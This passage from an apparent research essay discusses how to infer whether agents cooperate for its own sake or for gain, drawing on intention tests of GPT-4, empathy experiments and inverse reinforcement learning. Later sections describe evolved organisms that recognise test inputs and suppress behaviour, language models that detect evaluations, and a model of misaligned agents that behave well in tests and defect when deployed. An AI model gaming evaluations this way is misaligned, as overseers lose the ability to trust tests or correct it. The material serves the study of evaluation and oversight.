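They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the agent's own reasons under two conditions. The agent must choose the best available policy after every intervention, which requires it to know what has changed. It must also prefer the original action only when that action is strictly better than the alternative. The second condition matters when helping requires no sacrifice, because a selfish agent whose return is guaranteed then has no reason to help or to refuse, and may go on helping. Requiring a small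 sacrifice gives that agent a reason to refuse.

The behavioural version can also attribute intentions to a very simple system, since anything that responds to the intervention may qualify. For example, suppose a habitual cooperator helps when its partner's food tray is empty. If the experimenter guarantees the partner's welfare by filling the tray, the agent stops helping because it has lost its cue, yet it will seem to have intended the partner's welfare. Ward and colleagues say that the definition fits better the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

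Ward and colleagues apply it to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still travelled to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its journey. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end once the coin was in front of it. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent intended to get the coin.

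Both agents collect the coin in the original levels, just as terminal and instrumental cooperators both help when help is always returned. The experiment separated the two agents by breaking a link that had held throughout the first agent's training. But Ward and colleagues did not check every combination of outcomes, and an agent that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have kept going.

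### Why an announcement can mislead

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 advised seeking emergency help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention.

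In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the conversation towards monkeys and moved on once the user had said the word. The user saying "monkey" was thus an intended outcome, but only as a step towards "banana".

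The naive test produced a strange result in a translation task. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Fixing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a literal reading, GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. In that case, the added sentence changed what GPT-4 believed about the situation, and it had never intended to teach anyone. Or GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and naming the explosive made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. On the second reading, they say, GPT-4 may have intended to teach the user.

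As a control, the tester could have the user say that they did *not* know how to make C-4. This mentions the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome, so a refusal would suggest that the name alone had changed the behaviour.

The same problem can arise with cooperation. If an experimenter tells an agent that its partner will help whatever the agent does, the agent learns that the return is guaranteed, but it may also infer that the partner is generous or that someone is testing it. To control for this, the experimenter can use an equally long announcement that mentions returned help and describes the partner just as warmly, but in which the return still depends on what the agent does.

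### Four interventions in the donation game

The six changes set out earlier include three that alter what causes what: guaranteeing the return, making help miss the partner and offering a new way to help. Guaranteeing the partner's welfare is a fourth intervention of this kind. The predictions for each kind of cooperator are simple, but each intervention has side effects that can make them less clear.

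The experimenter can guarantee the return by programming the partner to help in every round. This also makes the agent richer than it would be in a normal game, because it no longer loses anything by refusing to help. A richer agent might be more generous, so it is better to keep the amount of returned help the same. To do this, the experimenter can record the help that one copy of the agent receives in a normal game, then give a second copy the same help at the same times, whatever the second copy does. If the second copy knows that its choices don't affect the help it receives and still helps as often as the first, it isn't helping to earn a return from this partner.

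The experimenter can break the same link by programming the partner never to help. A selfish agent should help neither a partner who always helps nor one who never does. If an agent helps only the partner who always helps, it is responding to how the partner treats it rather than to what it will get in return for helping. It may care only about generous partners, or being helped recently may trigger a habit of helping.

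The experimenter can guarantee the partner's welfare by giving it the full benefit b whenever the agent refuses to help. The agent can then keep c without making the partner worse off, so an agent that helps only out of concern should refuse. It should also refuse if the experimenter stops its help from reaching the partner, since its choice again makes no difference to the partner. The agent sees a well-fed partner in the first case and a hungry one in the second, so a habit triggered by signs of need should produce help only in the second, while a taste for the act of cooperating should produce it in both.

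The experimenter can also vary the probability m that help arrives. In a single round without observers, helping lowers the agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by mb on average. An agent with concern weight α should help out of concern as long as αmb is at least c. This means m must be at least r/α, where r is the cost-benefit ratio c/b. If α is 0.6 and r is 0.3, the agent should stop helping when m falls below 0.5. Lowering r to 0.15 should move that threshold to 0.25. An agent that helps out of habit is unlikely to match both predictions.

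An agent must learn what a new action does before the experimenter can test whether it will use that action to help. For example, the agent could learn, with no partner present, that pressing a lever sends food to a side chamber. The experimenter then puts a hungry partner in the chamber. The agent has never helped anyone with the lever, so pressing it can't be an old habit of helping. It might still be a general habit of pressing levers, so the experimenter should also test the agent with the chamber empty.

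The opposite test keeps the old action and reverses its effect. If the action that used to help the partner now takes food from it, an agent that cares about the partner should stop as soon as it understands the change, while an agent that cooperates out of habit will continue.

### From intended to terminal

Ward and colleagues' criterion doesn't distinguish terminal from instrumental cooperation, even when applied flawlessly, because agents also intend the means to their ends. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. It intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If any of these steps were certain to happen anyway, the robot could skip it.

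A selfish agent may also intend its partner's welfare. Suppose a hungry partner is too weak to return a favour and a fed one always returns it. Selfish and caring agents will both feed the partner, and both will stop if the experimenter guarantees that somebody else will feed it. Both intend the partner's welfare, but it matters to the selfish agent only because of the favour that follows.

An agent's cooperation is terminal only if it still values its partner's welfare when that welfare can't lead to any other gain for the agent. To test this, the experimenter first cuts every path from the partner's welfare to those gains all at once, so that the fed partner can't return the favour, nobody else learns of its recovery, and the agent doesn't profit from its survival in any other way. With the paths still cut, the experimenter then compares a condition in which the agent's help reaches the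 partner with one in which it doesn't. An agent that helps only when its help reaches the partner still values something about the partner's welfare. If the experimenter left the paths in place, a selfish agent could pass the test too.

The conclusion is reliable only if the list of paths is complete. An experimenter who forgets one, such as a shared food store that a healthy partner helps to fill, will mistake an instrumental cooperator for a terminal one.

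A value can also start as a means and become an end. An agent that learns from reward might find that its partner's gains regularly precede returned help, and come to value the gains themselves. If the experimenter then freezes its learning and removes every way the partner's gains could benefit it, the agent will still help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* reports a proposal by Piccinini and Schulz to call such cases "non-classical" altruism, because the agent desires another's well-being but acquired that desire through a process that served itself. By the definition used here, this cooperation is terminal, though the agent may stop valuing its partner's gains if learning resumes where they no longer benefit it.

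### Offering an easy escape

One causal path is especially hard to cut because it runs through the agent's own feelings. Someone who helps a person in pain may only want to stop feeling upset at the sight. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested this in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). Forty-four female students watched another young woman, Elaine, apparently receive electric shocks, and then had the chance to take the remaining shocks in her place. The experimenters varied how much empathy the students felt and how easily they could escape the sight of Elaine's suffering. A student who declined to take Elaine's place would have to watch eight more shocks if escape was difficult, and none if it was easy.

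The design closely matches Ward and colleagues' criterion. An easy escape guarantees that leaving also brings relief. If a student intends relief, leaving becomes just as good as helping, and much less painful.

Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies*, a teaching page, gives the share of students who helped in each group.

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 62% |
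| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

If each group had eleven students, these figures correspond to two, seven, ten and nine people, and the 62 percent should be 64 percent. Students with low empathy mostly left when escape was easy, as people seeking relief would. Students with high empathy helped at about the same high rate whether or not escape was easy, but groups of eleven are too small to rule out that easy escape had a modest effect on them.

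Later experiments found a similar pattern. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes one from 1983 that compared people who mainly felt distress with people who mainly felt empathy. When escape was difficult, the distressed participants were more likely to help than the empathic ones. This suggests that stronger feelings alone don't explain the earlier result. Toi and Batson had already tried the method without shocks in 1982. Students heard an interview with Carol, who had broken her legs in a car accident and fallen behind with her studies. Some tried to imagine her feelings, while others tried to stay objective. Escape was easy if Carol would be studying at home, and difficult if she would be in the student's class in a wheelchair. Again, easy escape reduced helping only among the students who had stayed objective.

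Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue that empathy produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. Critics have proposed several other ways helping might serve the helper, and testing each one requires its own intervention.

| Egoistic explanation | What the helper wants | How experimenters tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief from distress | To stop seeing the suffering | Let the person leave without helping |
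| Relief from sadness | A better mood | Improve the person's mood by other means before asking for help |
| Guilt or praise | To escape blame, or to earn approval | Vary these consequences, and check whether they are on the person's mind |
| Shared joy | To enjoy seeing the other recover | Withhold news of the recovery, or change how likely it is |

The evidence on these explanations is mixed. In 1973, Robert Cialdini and two colleagues found that people who had caused or witnessed harm helped more than others, but not if money or praise had cheered them up first. This supports the idea that some helping is a way to repair one's mood. Batson and his colleagues tested guilt and praise as explanations in five studies and found support for neither. In one study, participants named the colours of printed words. People do this more slowly when a word relates to something on their mind, so their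 speed can indicate whether they are thinking of rewards, punishments or the victim. Three further experiments tested shared joy, and their results did not fit that explanation either.

Leaving the room may not guarantee relief, because a student who feels strong empathy may expect to keep thinking about Elaine. In that case, only helping would relieve the student's distress. The participants may also have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz point out that asking people to rate their own sympathy can make them think they ought to feel some.

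An experimenter can answer some of these objections more easily with an artificial agent. Suppose that helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1, while closing a shutter and erasing its memory of the partner lowers it by only 0.2. The agent must choose while it still sees the partner, and must already know from an unrelated task what the shutter and the erasure do. An agent that wants only relief should choose the shutter and erasure. An agent that values the partner's welfare has no reason to, because the partner would still be hungry after the agent forgot about it.

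The agent could still be helping for the sake of some relief it might feel at the moment of helping. Intervening from outside can't separate that relief from the help that produces it, but examining the agent's internals might.

### Recovering rewards from behaviour

Machine learning researchers face a more general version of the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. Immediate reward is hard to distinguish from later value, since an agent that helps because helping is rewarding in itself can behave exactly like one that helps because it leads to a valuable state.

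Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that are consistent with a given pattern of behaviour. They assume that the agent chooses better actions more often but still with some randomness. Under that assumption, the reward for taking action a in state s is

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a)v(s') + v(s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and T(s'|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s'. The sum runs over all possible next states, and v is the value of each state. The discount factor γ corresponds to the continuation weight δ, so an experimenter can lower it by making another round less likely. The parameter λ measures how random the agent's choices are.

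An observer can measure π and T by watching for long enough, but the observations don't determine v. Cao and colleagues prove that for any values of v, the formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behaviour. In a world with ten states, the observer can choose all ten values of v freely, and watching the agent for longer in the same world does not narrow the choice.

Comparing two actions in the same state simplifies the formula, because v(s) is the same for both and cancels out:

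λ log[π(help)/π(refuse)] = (difference in immediate reward) + γ × (difference in later value).

Suppose that λ is 1 and the agent helps 80 per cent of the time. The left-hand side is then log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Helping might earn the agent 1.39 more units of reward immediately and make no difference later. Or the agent might give up 1 unit now to reach a state worth 2.65 units more, since at γ = 0.9, −1 + 0.9 × 2.65 is also about 1.39. Many other combinations of immediate and later reward fit equally well.

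Halving γ separates the explanations. The table gives the predicted rate of helping if the later values stay the same.

| Explanation | Immediate advantage of helping | Later advantage | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.45 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost now, return later | −1 | 2.65 | 80% | 55% | 27% |
| Some of each | 0.31 | 1.20 | 80% | 70% | 58% |

With 100 trials in each condition, the difference between 80 and 55 per cent is nearly four times its standard error. The tester can also calculate a mixture rather than guess at it, because rates of 80 and 70 per cent give two equations for the two advantages.

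Holding the later values fixed is exact if the return arrives in the next round and that round is the last. In a longer game, the later values also depend on γ. A partner's lasting goodwill is worth less when the relationship is likely to end soon, so an instrumental cooperator's cooperation rate would usually fall further than the table shows.

Some standard methods of inverse reinforcement learning hide the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues note that many of them tacitly assume a myopic agent, one that ignores the future. Applied to the agent above, such a method would attribute the whole 1.39 to immediate reward, even if the agent was helping for a later return. A tester who trusted the output would therefore tend to classify all cooperation as terminal.

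To measure λ, the experimenter can offer the agent a choice between 1 unit and nothing, with no partner and no later consequences. An agent with λ = 1 takes the unit 73 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 2 takes it 62 per cent of the time. An error in λ would distort all the later results, because the same 80 per cent rate of helping implies a total advantage of 1.39 if λ = 1 and 2.77 if λ = 2.

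An immediate reward for helping may come from concern for the partner, but the agent might instead find the act itself rewarding or enjoy instant relief. If concern is the only source, the advantage equals αb − c, so with b = 3 and c = 1, an advantage of 1.39 implies a concern weight α of about 0.80. Repeating the measurement with help that never reaches the partner shows how much of the advantage depends on the partner's gain.

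### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues prove that observing agents with the same reward in two environments, or with two discount factors, can determine the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect behaviour. The two situations must be "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that the agent's actions affect what happens next in sufficiently different ways. Otherwise, a false reward could fit the behaviour in both situations if the values in each were adjusted to match.

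Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace this condition with an equivalent one that is easier to check. The experimenter builds a matrix from the two discount factors and the transition probabilities. If there are n states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. These leave only one combination of the 2n unknown values free, which corresponds to the harmless constant.

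They also show when changing the discount factor alone is enough. With two actions, the transition matrix for helping minus the one for refusing must have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. The game against a GRIM partner meets this condition if its only two states are "partner still helping" and "partner has stopped". Helping in the first state keeps the agent there, while refusing moves it to the second, where neither action changes anything, so the difference has rank one. Changing the chance of another round could therefore reveal the full reward in this simple game.

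Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of environments will identify the full reward if part of the state changes by itself, unaffected by the agent or by anything else in the state, as the weather might. A tester interested in motives can tolerate this ambiguity. It concerns how much the agent likes sunshine, for example, and sunshine adds the same amount to the reward for helping and for refusing.

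A single environment can be enough to compare helping with refusing. If the partner returns help whatever the agent does, and nothing else depends on the choice, both actions lead to the same future, so the rate of helping shows the difference in immediate reward. An agent that helped for immediate reward would still help 80 per cent of the time, while one that helped for a later return would drop to 27 per cent. An announced last round works in the same way. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that, in games that end at a known time, behaviour in one environment can identify a reward that stays the same from round to round, provided that the agent's actions lead it through a sufficient variety of states.

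Comparing two environments can also reveal a false assumption. Cao and colleagues' theorem leaves open the possibility that no single reward fits the agent's behaviour in both, which would mean that its reward changed between them or that another assumption is false. This is hard to detect if the agent can only help or refuse. With ten states, there are twenty equations, and finding the values takes nineteen of them, leaving one as a check. A third action, such as giving half as much help, would add ten more checks.

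### Choosing the experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how few experiments are enough if the experimenter can choose any environment. To show why choosing the environment helps, they describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to square x, passing through square y on the way. The agent may value only x, or it may value y a little as well. Moving the walls so that it can no longer visit both on one short path reveals how it trades them off. In their example, the agent goes to y instead of x once x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

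Their general method is a series of forced choices. The experimenter first finds the states the agent likes best and least. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent either stay in one forever or move to the other and stay there, and its choice shows which it prefers. A single environment can hold many such pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. The agent then chooses between a guaranteed stay in some other state and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent values both options equally.

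The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the largest allowed error. With 16 states, finding the best takes four experiments and finding the worst takes four more. Another seven determine how much the agent values each of the other states, to within one hundredth of the difference between best and worst, for a total of fifteen. If the states include "both fed" and "only I am fed", the results include how much the agent would risk to have its partner fed as well.

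*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) obtains a similar result by adding a known reward to each state and leaving the environment unchanged. This is similar to offering the agent a reward for refusing to cooperate and raising it until the agent refuses. The paper also points out that when the observer doesn't choose the tasks, someone who sees the same task repeatedly may never identify the agent's own reward, so ten thousand rounds of logs from one job may not be enough for an operator to identify it.

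Amin and Singh call it unrealistic to assume that an experimenter has unlimited control over an agent's environment, but someone running a simulation comes close. The greater difficulty is that the agent must choose well in every environment it meets. An evolved agent may not do so in a world where it must either stay in one state forever or gamble on two others, because its ancestors never had to succeed in anything like that world.

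### What the agent must know

All these methods assume that the agent chooses nearly optimally, that its reward stays the same, and that it knows the new rules. If its choices are far from optimal, the experimenter can infer rewards that it doesn't have. The experimenter has more control over whether the other two assumptions hold.

An intervention may change the reward by raising a different concern, as naming the explosive may have done with GPT-4. An agent might likewise value a partner's gain more after reading an announcement about that partner. A partial check is to restore the original environment after the test while leaving the announcement in the agent's memory. If the agent doesn't return to its original 80 per cent, the announcement has had a lasting effect of its own.

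An agent that misunderstands the rules can behave exactly like one with mixed motives. In the worked case, the agent with mixed motives helps 70 per cent of the time when γ falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The purely instrumental agent gives up 1 unit for a later advantage of 2.65. If it believes that γ has fallen only to 0.70, it calculates −1 + 0.70 × 2.65, which is about 0.86, and also helps 70 per cent of the time. The tester would then report that the agent gains an immediate 0.31 from helping, when it actually gives up 1 unit.

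The planting task from the last-round probe can reveal this error, because the amount the agent will give up for the crop shows what continuation weight it actually uses. The tester can put that weight into the equation in place of 0.45.

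## Why behaviour alone may not settle the question

The planting task can show that an agent has misread the rules of a probe, but not that its ancestors evolved to pass the probe or that it is helping because it suspects a test. The tester also has to assume that the agent has a settled goal and pursues its goals competently. If either assumption is false, the tester can still infer the wrong motive from a faultless experiment.

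### When selection acts on the test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University ran into the first problem while studying how digital organisms come to withstand harmful mutations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes his account among first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs and robots. Ofria's organisms could perform tasks that let them run their code faster, and so replicate faster, and he wanted to keep that advantage from growing. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the others.

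Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment gave the organisms the same inputs every time. They had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop replicating, so the test did not detect their improvement.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution that the organisms met in their normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because the organisms now performed the tasks at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors.

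The organisms did not need to understand that they were in a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares such cases with weeds that evolved to look like crops. People pulled out the weeds they recognised, so the ones they mistook for crops survived.

A probe for motives could have the same effect. Suppose a developer runs a last-round probe in every generation and deletes the agents that refuse to help. Of 1,000 agents, 899 care about their partners and 100 exploit them whenever it pays. The last agent also exploits its partners, but helps when it sees the display that the probe always uses. Without the probe, it would have no advantage over the other 100 exploiters, but the probe removes them. If exploiting then gives it 10 per cent more offspring per generation than a caring agent, its descendants, all of which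 pass the probe, will outnumber those of the caring agents after 72 generations.

Probe results must therefore never determine which agents reproduce. The tester can copy agents out of the run, test the copies and delete them, without using the results to choose parents, change the scoring or decide when to stop. If the probes have to be part of the run, agents could evolve to exploit any regularity in them. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which neural networks were supposed to learn which items were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated the two, and the networks evolved to ignore the items and alternate between eating and not eating.

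A research group can keep to this rule, but a developer is unlikely to release an agent that has failed. Discarding failures is itself selection on the test, though a single round does limited damage. Suppose that 100 separate runs produce 10 terminal cooperators, which always pass, and 90 instrumental ones, which pass 5 per cent of the time. On average 14.5 agents pass, and the test reduces the instrumental share from 90 per cent to 31 per cent.

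The problem gets worse when the developer responds to each failure by adjusting the selection environment and trying again. If every attempt produces an instrumental cooperator with a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes in 20 attempts is 64 per cent. A developer who also breeds the next agents from those that passed repeats Ofria's experiment more slowly. Customers who copy agents that have passed do much the same, through the kind of selection Hendrycks expects among competing companies.

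The best defence is to keep some probes in reserve and use them only to check the others. If agents pass 95 per cent of the probes used to select them but only 60 per cent of equally hard reserved probes, selection has probably favoured passing those particular probes. A reserved probe can no longer serve as a check once a developer discards an agent for failing it. Ofria's solution isn't available here, because he could measure replication directly in the organisms' normal environment, whereas terminal and instrumental cooperators behave alike in theirs.

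### Suspecting a test

An agent that can model its situation may infer that it could be in a test. Suppose a selfish agent is told that this is the last round and that nobody is observing, and helping would lower its payoff by 1. The agent assigns probability s to this being a test, and expects that a tester who saw it refuse would replace it, lowering its payoff by 50. Refusing then has an expected loss of 50 × s, so the agent helps whenever s is at least 0.02. If being replaced would lower its payoff by 1,000, it would help whenever s is at least 0.001.

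The experimenter can lower s but can't bring it to zero, because a tester could fake any evidence that the agent is unobserved. The calculation has the same form as the one for punishment, except that the penalty and its probability come from the agent's own beliefs rather than from the experimenter.

Suspicion can also make a caring agent refuse. Suppose its concern weight (α) is 0.6 and helping would bring its partner 3 units, which the agent values at 1.8. If it believes that partners in tests aren't real and that failing a test has no consequences, helping is worth 1.8 × (1 − s) to it, which is less than the cost of 1 once s exceeds about 0.44. At s = 0.5, the selfish agent helps and the caring agent refuses, the reverse of what the probe is designed to find. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that nothing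 in a simulation has consequences.

Research from 2025 and 2026 reports that many language models, which are trained rather than evolved, can tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, and that this sometimes changes their behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews some of this research.

Even a small chance that an AI can recognise tests and behave well in them limits what repeated testing can show. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which an AI is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe one misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks. If it passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is unsafe fall below 1 in 20,000. They point out that this calculation assumes the AI behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. If there is a one in ten chance that an unsafe AI would recognise every test and behave well in it, the odds that it is unsafe are still about 1 in 10 after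 1,000 passes, and another million passes would not improve them.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if an agent's behaviour can depend on anything correlated with being tested, even weakly, no finite set of behavioural tests can single out its underlying aims. The tests can only narrow them down to a class of aims that would all produce the observed behaviour in those tests. This holds whether the dependence is accidental, like that of Ofria's organisms, or strategic, because the two look the same during testing. Tests can still find failures and establish limits on how an agent behaves in the conditions tested.

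The agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested can also help the tester, because the agent may misbehave in a test in case the opportunity is real. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a developer who gives an agent N tests and then, if satisfied, the real task. The developer makes the tests and the real task look alike and erases the agent's memory after each one. A misaligned agent gains R by behaving badly in the real task, loses 1 by behaving well in it, and gets nothing if the developer doesn't deploy it.

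Since the agent can't tell the episodes apart, it has to behave well with the same probability, g, in all of them. If the developer deploys only agents with a perfect record, the agent's expected payoff is

gᴺ × [(1 − g)R − g].

Maximising this gives g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R = 1 and a single test, g is 0.25, so the agent fails the test three times out of four. With nine tests, g rises to 0.45, but the chance of passing all nine is below 1 in 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests the developer can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly, even if the agents have imperfect clues about which episode is real. The tests cannot screen out an agent that always knows which episode is real.

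This is encouraging for a developer who fears a hostile agent. It helps less with an agent that cooperates out of self-interest, since that agent would usually rather help than lose its place. Chen and colleagues show that the developer can get such an agent to behave well in both the tests and the real task. The good behaviour lasts as long as the agent remains uncertain whether it is being tested, but the developer learns nothing about its motive.

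The method also depends on tests that look like the real task, but a test for motives has to be unusual to tell the explanations apart. A tester can reduce this conflict by using situations that arise in the job itself, such as when a working relationship ends or a partner loses the power to retaliate. The agent then has less reason to suspect a test, though the tester also has less control over the situation.

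### Goals and the ways of pursuing them

To infer a goal from behaviour, a tester has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

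Without assumptions about the planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce the observed actions. An agent that feeds its partner every day might value the partner's welfare and pursue it well. It might also value nothing and follow a fixed rule, or get its only reward from doing exactly what it does. It might even want its partner to starve but always choose the action that least serves that goal.

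The last explanation is implausible, but more realistic planning errors cause the same problem. The agent from the last section gives up 1 unit now for a later return, and should help only about 27 per cent of the time when no later round can follow. Suppose it also tends to repeat its last action, and that after a long run of helping this adds 1 unit to the apparent advantage of helping. It now helps 50 per cent of the time. A tester who assumes that its errors are random will conclude that it values helping as much as keeping the unit. If the benefit to the partner is 3 units, that implies a concern weight of one third, even though the agent has no concern for its partner.

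The tester can catch this error by stopping the help from reaching the partner, since the agent will still help half the time. That control works only because the error has nothing to do with who benefits. Suppose agent E has no concern for others, but expects to get back 0.6 units for every unit its partner gains, in every situation and whatever the evidence. This is a precise version of the unrevisable belief that Stich described, so E's cooperation is instrumental. Yet in a donation game E behaves exactly like agent B from the earlier sections, which has a concern weight of 0.6 and no patience. Both help as long as the cost-benefit ratio is at most 0.6, stop when their help no longer reaches the partner, and are indifferent to the number of rounds left.

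This weakens the identifiability results from the last section, which assume that errors in the agent's choices are random noise of a known form. Amin and Singh distinguish harmless ambiguity about the units of reward from ambiguity that more experiments can remove. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind, which comes from not knowing how the agent goes wrong. Testing in more environments need not remove this ambiguity, because E makes the same mistake in all of them.

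Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. By that measure, "it follows this rule and values nothing" is among the simplest explanations, because it takes little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation is also about as simple as one with the opposite goal and a planner that always fails, because turning one into the other takes only a couple of minus signs.

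This argument may prove too much. By the same reasoning, a physicist could replace every law of nature with a single "law" that lists all events, and few people would call that a reason to distrust physics. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than its empty rivals. If an agent contains a set of values and a planner that acts on them, describing those parts may be the shortest way to reproduce its behaviour. This reply somewhat weakens the explanation that the agent merely follows a rule, but not the mirror-image explanation, which uses the same parts with the signs reversed.

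Armstrong and Mindermann still think that a few assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour might be enough to solve the problem, though the assumptions can't come from observation alone. A tester might assume, for example, that an agent plans about partners as well as it plans about crops, and then measure how well it plans about crops. This rules out the mirror image but not E, whose error concerns only partners. Delton and colleagues' work on an agent's lingering belief that it will meet a partner again shows how selection could favour such an error.

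Knowing the selection environment could help. Armstrong and Mindermann mention the idea of treating people's biases as good solutions, given limited computing power, to the problems their ancestors faced. They doubt that anyone can do this in practice for humans, and object that it would treat evolution's goals as our own. An experimenter who built the selection environment is better placed, because they can calculate which errors would have done little harm there. If partners in that environment almost always repaid help, E's mistaken belief would have made little difference to its ancestors, and the tester should take that belief seriously as an explanation. The objection about goals still applies, because evolved agents need not value their score.

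### When there may be no motive to find

Behaviour may also fail to settle the question because the agent has no motive that covers the situation in the probe. Suppose an agent has a single internal signal that rises when helping is about to turn out well. In its selection environment, a partner's gain always led to returned help, so one signal was enough to track both. If a tester then arranges for the partner to gain without returning anything, the agent's network will still produce some output, but that output may depend on the brightness of the display or the order of the announcements. It may be pointless to ask which of the two outcomes the agent valued, because nothing in it ever distinguished them.

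Another agent might have two separate signals, one for the partner's gain and one for the expected return. In the selection environment the two would always rise together, so selection would act only on their combined strength and leave the balance between them to chance. This agent has a definite motive that can't be identified from its ordinary behaviour, but a good probe can detect it.

The tester can look for the difference by repeating the probe with changes that shouldn't matter. Suppose 400 copies of an agent see the partner's gain before their own cost, and 80 per cent help. Another 400 see the cost first, and 30 per cent help. Chance can't explain a gap that large, and neither can a fixed concern weight, because the gain and the cost are the same in both versions. A rate that hardly changes across many such versions is evidence of a settled motive.

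People's values can be unsettled in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values. In another study, people judged which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after the researchers argued for one of the answers. An agent that can learn might likewise settle on a motive during the probe, in which case the tester would have helped create the motive that the test detects.

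The agent may still have a motive under some conditions. The tester can start with conditions that were common in the selection environment and move away from them in steps, for example by lowering the chance of another round from 0.9 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0. If the agent's threshold follows one formula down to 0.3 but varies with the colour of the display at 0, the agent has a motive over most of the range and perhaps none at 0.

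Some philosophers would say that there is nothing more to an agent's motives than patterns in its behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, attributing beliefs and goals to a system is justified by how well it predicts what the system does. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this description is useful whatever is going on in the bear's head. On this view, an agent has a motive only as far as the pattern in its behaviour extends. Finding where the pattern breaks down is useful to an operator, because nobody should rely on the agent's cooperation, or predict its betrayal, in those conditions.

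### Agents that never behave differently

If motives are patterns in behaviour, two agents that behave identically in every environment don't differ in any way that matters, and the trouble over B and E disappears. Amin and Singh's definition of equivalence supports this reply. They call two reward functions over the same states behaviourally equivalent if the same policies are optimal for both, whatever actions are available, however those actions change the state, and however patient the agent is. They say such functions are not really "different", only different representations of the same incentives. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for the same states, just as an amount of money is the same in dollars and in cents.

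The definition is reasonable, but it covers far more situations than a tester can observe. Most terminal and instrumental cooperators are not equivalent in this sense, since they behave differently once helping no longer benefits them. They only look equivalent in the environments tested so far. If a situation has 10 features that can each be present or absent, such as an observer or a final round, there are 1,024 combinations, and a tester could try them all. With 20 features there are more than a million, and 1,000 probes would cover less than a tenth of 1 per cent of them. Two agents that differ in only a few combinations would almost certainly appear identical.

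Amin and Singh compare rewards over a fixed set of states, but deployment adds situations that nobody listed in advance. Two agents might assign the same values to all ten states in the laboratory but different values to an eleventh that occurs only in deployment, such as one in which the agent controls its partner's power supply.

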